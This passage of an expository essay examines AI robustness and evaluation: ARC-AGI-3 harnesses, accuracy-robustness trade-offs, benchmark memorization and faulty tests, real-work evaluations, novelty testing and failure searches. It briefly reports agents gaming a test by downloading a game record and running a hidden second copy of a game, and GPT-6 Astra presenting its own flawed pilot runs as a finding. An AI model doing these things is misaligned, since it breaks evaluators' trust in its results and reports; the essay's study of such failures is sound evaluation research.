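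The rules don't have to be in code, however. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov compared his full method with versions that left parts of it out. In the simplest version, the agent only had to keep a description of the game in ordinary text, though it could still write short programs. With GPT-5.5 at the higher of two reasoning settings, this version scored 72.5 percent. The full method scored 74.8 percent but used more than three times as much computing. A better model and more reasoning made a bigger difference. The average score of all four versions rose from 34 percent with GPT-5.4 at the lower setting to 73 percent with GPT-5.5 at the higher one.

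Several sets of rules can fit the same moves, so an agent's rules can match every past frame and still be wrong. Agents can also get stuck on a wrong idea. In one of Rodionov's runs, the full method with GPT-5.5 at the higher setting scored 4.8 percent on a game, while the other three combinations of model and setting scored between 48 and 100 percent on it. In another run, the agent took 1,008 actions on an opening level with a baseline of 61. Rodionov ran each game only once per setting, so he couldn't measure how often this happens.

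But an agent that compares its predictions with results at least has a way to detect its errors. KataGo could not detect its error during a game until its ring of stones was nearly captured, because none of its predictions had obviously failed before then.

### How much does the harness contribute?

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July puzzled OpenAI's staff, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. They found two causes in the standard harness. First, after every action, the harness deleted the private reasoning that the model writes before replying. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness deleted the oldest part of the game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

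OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises older material when the record gets too long. These two changes raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) reports a roughly fivefold improvement, but it compares the new score on the public games with the 7.8 percent from the harder hidden games.

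Other harnesses raised the same model's score much further. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the 25 public games, including one from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026).

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI: keeps reasoning, summarises old moves | 38.3% |
| *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*: states a prediction with each batch of actions | 85.1% |
| Rodionov: rules in text | 96.0% |
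| Rodionov: rules in code, replayed against past moves | 98.8% |

Given the rules in text, the model finished every level, using 41 percent fewer actions in total than the human baselines. GPT-5.6 came out after the public games and may have been trained on them. But any such training is the same for every row, so it alone can't explain the differences between rows. The last three harnesses also let the model write and run programs, which the human testers couldn't do.

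According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that it tests every model the same way, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. Chollet and his colleagues had already explained in *ARC-AGI-3* that they distrust harnesses because people can build their own knowledge of the games into them, and the score then partly measures those people's intelligence. In one example from early testing, researchers built a harness while looking at three of the games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one other game, but stayed at 0 on another.

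That is a good argument against harnesses full of advice about the games, but OpenAI's two settings only let the model remember and contain no such advice. A person who forgot everything after each move and had to continue from a few notes would probably do badly too, and the human testers kept their memories. So a harness that keeps the model's reasoning is fairer for comparing models with people, while the standard one is better for comparing companies' models under identical conditions. ARC Prize has published both scores since September, but still thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

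GPT-6 Astra's scores at different reasoning levels suggest that remembering past play may matter as much as keeping the reasoning. With the standard harness, it scored 17.5 percent at the low level and 62.7 percent at the maximum. With OpenAI's settings, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every level, even with reasoning set to "none". At that level there should be little private reasoning to keep, so most of the gain probably came from how the harness handled the long record of moves.

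Robustness depends on the whole system, including the harness in which a company runs the model. When conditions change, a poor harness can keep a capable model from learning what is different.

### How new were the games?

Results on the hidden games are good evidence that the best models can adapt to novelty. No model could have looked up the rules of these games. A leak is unlikely but possible, because the foundation has to send the semi-private games through the companies' servers to test their models. Results on the public games are weaker evidence. In an early trial with a public game, one of Rodionov's agents apparently downloaded a record of it from the web. Another seems to have started a second copy of a game to try moves that wouldn't count. He discarded those results and closed these loopholes before the runs he reports.

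Sceptics can object that only the individual games were new. Every developer has known what an ARC-AGI-3 game looks like since March 2026, and to some extent since the trial versions of 2025. The foundation warned that developers could train models on large numbers of imitations. Outsiders can't see whether the companies did this, but the earlier puzzles give some reason to suspect it. In Chollet's terms, a hidden game is still new to the developers, though it belongs to a kind they already know.

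Training on imitations could teach a model to try each key first, look for a goal and expect the next level to add something. This would help a lot, but the model would still have to work out the rules of each hidden game. The human testers, many of whom had presumably played other video games, also had useful habits. The scores therefore support the claim that the best models can learn new rules within a kind of task their developers know about, but they are weaker evidence about a kind of task that nobody prepared for. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. But that game is a sequel, so it too was only partly new.

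The comparison with people also leaves out what each side knew at the start. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the new game, whereas Chollet's 2019 definition also counts earlier knowledge and experience. A language model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so using half as many actions as a person doesn't make it the more efficient learner overall. The model also cost more. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost 18,817 dollars, or about 340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its testers about 13 dollars per game before bonuses. These are serious objections to calling the model more intelligent than the testers, but they matter less for robustness, which depends mainly on whether a system copes with the change at all.

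The design of the games limits the conclusions more. The games are deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same effect), so one failed prediction shows that a rule is wrong or incomplete. Where chance plays a part, as in traffic, a failed prediction may be due to chance, and an agent that rewrote its rules after each one would keep discarding good rules. The games also pause while the agent thinks, and it can restart a level after losing, though this uses up some actions. The pilots whose aircraft began to roll had neither advantage. Each game also has a fixed goal, which the agent can recognise once it has finished a level. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and does not regard GPT-6 Astra as a general AI.

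The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes the test's subject as open-ended innovation. Such a test would remove the fixed goals, but it need not include chance, time pressure or mistakes that can't be undone.

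## Does a higher score carry over to changed conditions?

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which did very well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, are also at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Their results suggest that a high score is a good sign for changed conditions, but KataGo is a counterexample because it is superhuman at ordinary Go and still misjudges rings of stones.

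People who say that performance and robustness trade off may mean that the two conflict in principle, so no system could have both in full. They may mean only that the two compete for training effort, a problem a bigger budget could solve. Or they may mean that a system was trained only for performance, so its training didn't reward robustness. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others, and each calls for a different response.

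### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that accuracy and robustness can conflict in principle. In their example, a program has to predict a label that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. It receives one number that equals the label 95 percent of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also receives d weak clues, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η times the label, where η is small.

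Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak clue has the right sign only 51.2 percent of the time. But for a label of +1, the average of all 10,000 weak clues is centred on 0.03 with a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so it almost never falls below zero. A program that predicts from this average is right 99.9 percent of the time, which makes it more accurate than one that predicts from the reliable number.

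Now an adversary may shift every number by up to 2η, or 0.06. This can't change the sign of the reliable number, but it can move the average of the weak clues from 0.03 to −0.03.

| What the program relies on | Without the adversary | With the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| The reliable number | 95% | 95% |
| The average of the weak clues | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Combining the clues more cleverly doesn't avoid this. After the attack, a case with label +1 and a correct reliable number looks like an ordinary case with label −1 and a wrong reliable number. A program that answers one of them correctly must get the other wrong. The reliable number is wrong in 5 percent of ordinary cases, and a program that is 99 percent accurate without the adversary makes mistakes in at most a fifth of these. With the adversary, it is therefore right in at most a fifth of the 95 percent of cases that now look the same,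 which is 19 percent.

In general, if the reliable number is right with probability p, and the program's accuracy without the adversary is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

δ × p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a program that is 96 percent accurate without the adversary can be at most 76 percent accurate under attack, while one that is 95 percent accurate without the adversary can still be 95 percent accurate under attack.

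More training data wouldn't help, since the proof holds even if the program knows all the probabilities exactly. The conflict comes from an assumption, which Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge, that no program for this task is both robust and very accurate. A program can exceed 95 percent accuracy only by using clues that the adversary can reverse without changing the right answer. It is less clear whether photographs are like this. Human vision seems to be both accurate and robust, but Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best programs on some benchmarks, possibly because the programs use brittle clues that people ignore.

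Go doesn't fit the assumption, because an adversary can only make legal moves and the rules determine whether the resulting ring is in danger. A player who counts liberties correctly will judge both ordinary groups and rings correctly, and a perfect player would have no weakness to exploit. So KataGo's vulnerability didn't come from a conflict between playing well and being robust.

### When robustness is affordable but nothing rewards it

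Making a network robust can still have major drawbacks. The usual defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, which looks for the most damaging small change to each training picture and trains the network on the changed picture. Tsipras and colleagues point out that this takes more computing time and may need more data. In their experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy when they used the full set of training pictures, although it improved accuracy when they used only a few.

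Builders can decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness to attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's error rate under attack into its ordinary error rate and the share of pictures it classifies correctly but would get wrong after a small change. If a classifier gets 5 percent of pictures wrong and an attacker can make it misclassify another 20 percent, the total is 25 percent. A builder might accept 10 percent ordinary errors to reduce the second part to 8 percent and the total to 18 percent. Zhang and colleagues' training method balances the two parts, and it won a 2018 contest with about 2,000 submissions.

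KataGo's ordinary play got worse over nine rounds of defence, apparently because the two competed for training effort. A larger network or longer training might have restored its strength. But a lack of reward better explains its original weakness, since the changed cases were too rare to matter, as in the break-even example. This is even clearer for the CoinRun agent, which gained nothing in training by looking for the coin until the researchers moved it. Moving it in a few levels was an easy remedy.

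### Better models on a rebuilt test

In image recognition, researchers found that better models also tended to do better after many kinds of change. If robustness and performance conflicted in most tasks, we would expect the reverse.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test. The newest models lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if the drop came from developers tuning their models to the old test over the years. The models' ranking stayed almost exactly the same, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one.

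In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar patterns with other shifts, such as those in satellite images and wildlife camera photographs. When they plotted each model's accuracy before a shift against its accuracy afterwards, the points lay close to a line. This was true across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

Scores can follow such a line and still drop when conditions change. Suppose each model's new score is 1.1 times its old score, minus 20 points. A model that scored 80 percent then falls to 68, and one that scored 90 falls to 79. The better model stays ahead and loses slightly less, but it makes about twice as many mistakes as before.

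D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of a single classifier whose nearly identical standard scores were a poor guide to their scores on pixelated pictures. This is consistent with the overall correlation, because a line can fit models scoring from 60 to 90 percent very well without usefully predicting the differences between models a tenth of a point apart. Pixelation is also an artificial distortion, and Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some of those. The correlation was also weaker for a program that looks for tumours in tissue images when it had to work with images from a new hospital.

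A higher score on the ordinary test can even go with a lower score under changed conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when the training data contain errors and many irrelevant details. For example, a network may learn a picture's wrong label from an irrelevant detail in the background. This does little harm in the ordinary test if the detail barely varies there, but if it varies a lot under the changed conditions, the networks that fitted their training data best may do worst.

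In 2025, Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues found that a rising line can hide failures of this kind. They searched the shifted test sets for groups of pictures on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Such groups sometimes made up more than half of a set. To see how this is possible, take a shifted test with 70 fairly ordinary pictures and 30 unusual ones:

| Model | Ordinary pictures right | Unusual pictures right | Total |
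|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 70% |
| Stronger | 63 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 78% |

The stronger model has the better total score, so this would appear as a success on the usual plot. But the weaker model is the better choice for anyone who mostly deals with the unusual pictures. The researchers looked for these groups on purpose, so we can't infer from their results how often users meet such a mixture.

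Deliberate attacks gave a different result from natural shifts, even in total scores. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) reports that Su and colleagues compared 18 image classifier designs and found that the more accurate ones were more vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes. All these classifiers are old, and the comparison doesn't show that accuracy itself caused the vulnerability. But it shows that a model can perform better than others after a natural shift and still do worse against an adversary.

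### New words and new numbers

A tester can easily change a word problem without changing the method of solving it. One example is "A baker sells 12 rolls in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many does she sell?" The tester can replace the baker with a florist, or 12 with 17. A language model that has only memorised the answer, 36, will get the version with 17 wrong.

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple built a test of this kind called GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. The models of the time were less accurate when the numbers changed, though the strongest lost little. Accuracy fell further when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average. Some models subtracted the smaller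 fruit from the total. The worst-affected model's accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points.

A lower score after a problem's numbers are changed does not always mean the model was relying on memory, because the new numbers can make the arithmetic harder. A model that passes has shown only that it can apply a method to other numbers, which a calculator can also do. It may still fail to notice when the method no longer applies.

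In 2025, Kaixuan Huang and other researchers tested for this by writing two new versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. The original method still solved one version, while the other was worded similarly but required a different method. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the problems that required a different method than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored about 13 points lower. Part of the drop may be because the new problems were harder. But some models applied the familiar method without checking whether it still fitted, much as the chess experts kept seeing the smothered mate. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than these two, and their near-perfect play on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games is better evidence that they can solve unfamiliar problems.

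Remembering published problems was still inflating models' scores in 2026. The evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and automatic tests check its changes. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three newer models about these problems, with up to 15 attempts per problem. All three could reproduce specific details of some problems or their original solutions. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of the description and the fix.

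A model that recites a solution might also have been able to find it unaided, but OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the description didn't require. In its private reasoning, the model recalled the option from a later release of the software.

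### From benchmark scores to real work

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 partly because of memorization, but also because its tests were often faulty. It asked experienced engineers to examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. In 59.4 percent of them, faults in the tests or the description made the problem extremely difficult or impossible. Some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for improvements that nobody had asked for.

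That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A programmer who failed all of them but solved every other problem would score 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, so further gains might have come as much from memory or luck as from skill. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later audited it and estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken too.

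Automatic tests can also be too easy to pass. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some failed to fix the problem.

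That allowance was necessary because reviewers disagree. When METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, they approved only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower on average with human reviewers than with the automatic tests. Without it, the difference was 35 points.

This comparison is unusually informative because only the judge changed, while the problems and the code stayed the same. The models may have been capable of better code, since they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers can usually revise their work. METR thinks better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

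In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainer would accept a change. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers write a list of requirements for each task, and a change that misses an essential one scores zero. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds larger tasks and requirements that the instructions don't state. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place, a good programmer will also fix the same bug in similar code nearby.

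| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1 percent on version 2.0 for Claude Fable 5.2.

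The table gives a recent example of accuracy on a line. The correlation between the two versions' scores is 0.94, and each additional point on version 1.1 goes with about 2.5 points on version 2.0. Much of that correlation comes from the two leading models. Among the other six, it is 0.73. The line predicts a score of about 32 percent on version 2.0 for SWE-2, given its score on version 1.1, but the model scored 8 points lower and fell from third place to sixth. The two versions come from the same company and use much the same method, so the shift between them is smaller than the shift from a benchmark to a job. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says there is not enough information to judge the quality of the earlier version.

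Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Human graders checked the results against the standards Epoch sets for its employees. In the first round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

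The remaining requirements were often the important ones. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a main finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. However, they had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it properly on the first attempt.

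A second round in November included the two models at the top of Epoch's index. Their index scores were nearly equal, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Hong found that the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own work to better work by people.

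With so few tasks, a different selection might have given a different gap. An index also averages over abilities that a particular job may not need. In an earlier comparison, reported by Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but was 3 points behind in software engineering. Part of the November gap may also reflect how well the models understand what a user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what users want. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits Epoch's results.

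Another model came first when the jobs were different. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although the model did badly at software engineering. So even a test based on real work may not predict which model will be better at a different job.

These gaps are also shrinking. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI completes a freelance project at least as well as the professional a client paid to do it. When the index came out, the best system did this on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2. Part of the increase came from a better harness.

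Employers leave unsaid much of what a benchmark task usually states, so a model may do poorly on real work because the job is harder rather than because the model lacks robustness. METR's study avoids this problem for one change, but Epoch's tasks differ from benchmarks in content, instructions and grading all at once.

### Failures that an average hides

Correlations across models are most useful for shifts that somebody has already measured. If 50 classifiers' scores after a hospital changes its cameras correlate closely with their ordinary scores, a developer can use the next classifier's ordinary score to estimate how it will do with the new cameras. A classifier that does much worse than its estimate deserves a closer look. For a shift that nobody has measured, the estimate depends on the new shift resembling the old ones. The tissue images show that even a change of hospital can weaken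 the correlation.

A rare failure hardly affects the line. Suppose a model gets about 90 percent of cases right on a shifted test with 10,000 cases, but always fails on a kind that turns up once in 2,000. This lowers its score by at most 0.05 points. Chance alone moves such a score by about 0.3 points between samples, so a model with the fault and one without it would look the same. If the fault means that a car doesn't brake, it matters far more than a 0.05-point drop suggests.

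An adversary can make the rare case happen every time, so how often it occurs in ordinary use no longer matters, and neither does the average that the line predicts. Including one known attack in the test doesn't help much. Anyone who had plotted the improved KataGo's results against the original adversary would have concluded that the weakness was gone, but the adversary only needed more training to start winning again.

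## How can a test cover conditions nobody has listed?

A tester can't deliberately include a condition that nobody has foreseen, because choosing the condition means foreseeing it. Once the test is public, developers can prepare for the condition too, as KataGo's developers did for the ring. But a condition that one person knows about can still surprise the people who built a system. Testers can also look for failures, or estimate how many remain, without first listing possible causes.

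### Letting someone else choose the surprise

*Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), from the US military research agency DARPA, announced a research programme called SAIL-ON with an example from chess. Ted Senator, who ran the programme, asked what an AI system would do if the rules changed mid-game, so that rooks moved like bishops or the aim was to capture all the pawns. The system would have to detect that something had changed, work out what, adapt its play and update its model of the world.

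Researchers in this field had often tested their own agents on novelties they had chosen themselves. SAIL-ON instead kept ten teams that built agents apart from six that tested them, as Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), who include Senator, explain in *Introduction to open-world AI*. The builders didn't know which changes the testers had prepared. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 rely on the same separation. To avoid testing only one sort of surprise, the programme distinguished eight kinds of novelty:

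| What is new | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | A piece that captures another also leaves the board |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
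| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

In each trial, an agent first played ordinary games. The testers then introduced one change, without telling the agent when, and kept it for the rest of the trial. They scored noticing and adapting separately. An agent got credit for noticing only if it reported the change after it happened and had raised no false alarm before.

For adapting, the testers compared the agent with a baseline, a good agent that had no means of dealing with novelty. One score divided the agent's results after the change by the baseline's results before it. Another was

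agent's results after the change / (agent's results after + baseline's results after).

Suppose the baseline wins 50 percent of games before the change and 20 percent after it, while the agent wins 40 percent after it. The first score is 40/50 = 0.8, and the second is 40/(40 + 20) = 0.67. The first score would also fall if the change made the game harder. The second is less affected by added difficulty because the agent and the baseline both face the same change.

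Noticing a change and adapting to it turned out to be surprisingly independent. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that plays Monopoly, in which players buy properties and charge each other rent until only one is solvent. Under the normal rules, the agent won 76 percent of games against three simple programs. An independent team then tested it on hidden changes to the game.

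| Change | Difficulty, according to the testers | Noticed | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes of property or action | Easy | 40% | 71% |
| | Medium | 47% | 65% |
| | Hard | 48% | 29% |
| Different values, such as rents | Easy | 90% | 70% |
| | Medium | 90% | 94% |
| | Hard | 75% | 62% |
| Properties moved or regrouped | Easy | 52% | 75% |
| | Medium | 32% | 78% |
| | Hard | 32% | 82% |

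The agent failed to detect most of the rearranged boards but played at least as well on them as before. It calculated the value of each move from the current layout and rents, so it could probably play correctly on a new board without detecting the change. With the hardest new classes, it detected the change about half the time but won only 29 percent of games, barely more than the 25 percent expected among four equal players. Another team's agent won 43 percent of games with these classes, so better play was possible.

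Holder and colleagues similarly concluded that, across the whole programme, adapting well did not directly depend on noticing changes accurately. Agents that could describe a change did not adapt to it much better. The testers also judged difficulty poorly, at least for this agent, which won most often on the rearrangements they had labelled hard. Holder and colleagues say that nobody has found a clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance.

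People coped far better than agents with changes to a game based on Angry Birds, in which players fire birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested 47 people and 11 agents on eight such changes. The table shows how often people and two versions of the DQN agent solved the changed tasks after some practice.

| Change | People | DQN, no further learning | DQN with a component for adapting |
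|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs or blocks have a new colour | 95% | 65% | 79% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 6% | 73% |
| Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 75% |
| Slingshot is on the other side | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravity is inverted | 92% | 0% | 1% |

The people had only four changed tasks in which to adapt, while the agents had 40. People noticed the change in 96 percent of trials, usually at the first changed task, but they were expecting something because they had been answering a question about novelty after every task. The testers told the adapting agents when the change began.

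The agents got these zeros because they aimed with a ready-made trajectory planner that assumed normal gravity and a slingshot on the left. They could learn to choose different targets but could not correct the planner. An agent can adapt only the parts of itself that its designers allowed it to change, and a designer who never imagines inverted gravity has no reason to let it change the planner. These agents are much weaker than the models of late 2026, which can write a new planner for an unfamiliar game.

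Testers also need a steady supply of surprises. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) describes a partly automatic method in which a program proposes changes and people select and implement them. This produced six changes to a version of the shooting game Doom. An agent that won 99.1 percent of ordinary games won between 0 and 52.6 percent of the changed games, depending on the change. But when a proposed change didn't hurt the agent much, the researchers could replace it with another within four hours, so these figures don't show how a typical change would affect the agent.

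The builders in SAIL-ON still knew that a change was coming and that it would last, and they later learned what the eight kinds of change were. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), the testers also released some of the novelties they had already used from time to time, to help teams improve before the next evaluation. The testers could hide only what they had thought of themselves, and Holder and colleagues acknowledge that "true open-world tasks are those we have not yet considered". Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check the results.

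### Searching for failures

A search can find a failure that neither the builders nor the testers imagined, as the adversaries that beat KataGo did. But an adversary that has found one reliable trick has no reason to look for another, and a tester wants to know about all of them. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes a search that deliberately collects varied failures. Its target was TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. It then repeats three steps:

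1. Take a situation from the collection and alter it slightly.
2. Measure how much better another football program does in that situation than TiZero.
3. Keep the situation if TiZero does worse there than in the one currently stored for that cell and that comparison program.

The result is a map of TiZero's weaknesses, including one involving offside. Samvelyan applied the same idea to language models, replacing positions on the pitch with kinds of harmful request, and developers used the method to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3. The researcher still decides how the failures should vary. If a program plays badly only in the last minute of a match, a map based on the position of the ball won't show that.

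Searches like these need a simulator and a score that a computer can calculate. When only a person can judge whether an answer is right, testers can pay people to search. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost did this in *Beat the Machine* (2011) for a program that looked for web pages containing hate speech, so that advertisers could avoid them.

Ordinary sampling is very inefficient for such a program. Suppose one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the program misses 5 percent of those pages. A random sample of 20,000 pages will include about 20 with hate speech, and the program will miss about one of them. To find that miss, a tester has to read all 20,000 pages. Testers can save work by checking only the cases where the program is unsure, but Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* points out that this leaves confident wrong answers unchecked.

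Attenberg and colleagues had to redesign their system several times. At first they paid a cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each page the program got wrong, but people waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the system began showing the program's classification immediately, many people submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, because those were easier to find. Others submitted random pages and claimed the program was wrong. The researchers therefore set separate tasks for missed hate speech and false alarms, and made the payment proportional to the program's confidence in its wrong answer.

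With this design, the program misclassified 27 percent of submitted pages, compared with 9 percent of a sample spread evenly over its confidence levels. For a second program, which looked for adult content, the figures were over 25 percent and 16 percent. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because people could see the verdict before submitting a page and leave out their failed attempts. The kind of error is more informative than the error rate. In a quarter of the errors that people found, the program was 100 percent confident that the page was harmless, while most errors in the ordinary sample were borderline cases. The errors were also similar enough that another program could learn to recognise them, which suggests that whole types of page were missing from the original program's training.

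*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge that likewise rewarded people for finding photographs that image classifiers mislabelled. Neither project measures how often a system fails in normal use, because people were looking for failures. People also search where they expect to find failures, and few would have thought of surrounding a large group of KataGo's stones with a ring.

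### Checking answers against each other

Someone still has to recognise a failure when a search produces one, which is difficult when the system is better at the task than any person or when the right answer isn't known yet. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes comparing a system's answers with each other instead. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives only 40 percent for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament.

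Chess has many relations of this kind. When a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning. Without pawns or castling, a position is worth the same after any rotation or reflection of the board. Fluri and colleagues checked whether such relations hold in the ratings of Leela Chess Zero, which run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table shows how often its ratings of two equivalent positions differed by more than a given amount.

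| Second position | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board, no pawns | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| After the engine's own recommended move | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| After the only legal move | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| The two sides' pieces exchanged | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

These failures are rare, but some are serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero, because White could now checkmate. An amateur who can't play at Leela's level can still see from the two numbers that something is wrong.

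Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also bred positions to make the disagreement as large as possible, and found up to nine times as many of the worst failures as with random sampling. They also found inconsistencies in Stockfish, another superhuman engine. Martin and colleagues later found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper, so a failure at one setting may not occur at another.

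In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to six language models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked each model to evaluate a chess position, written as a line of text that lists the pieces row by row, and then an equivalent position. They counted the two evaluations as consistent if the difference was no more than the value of three pawns.

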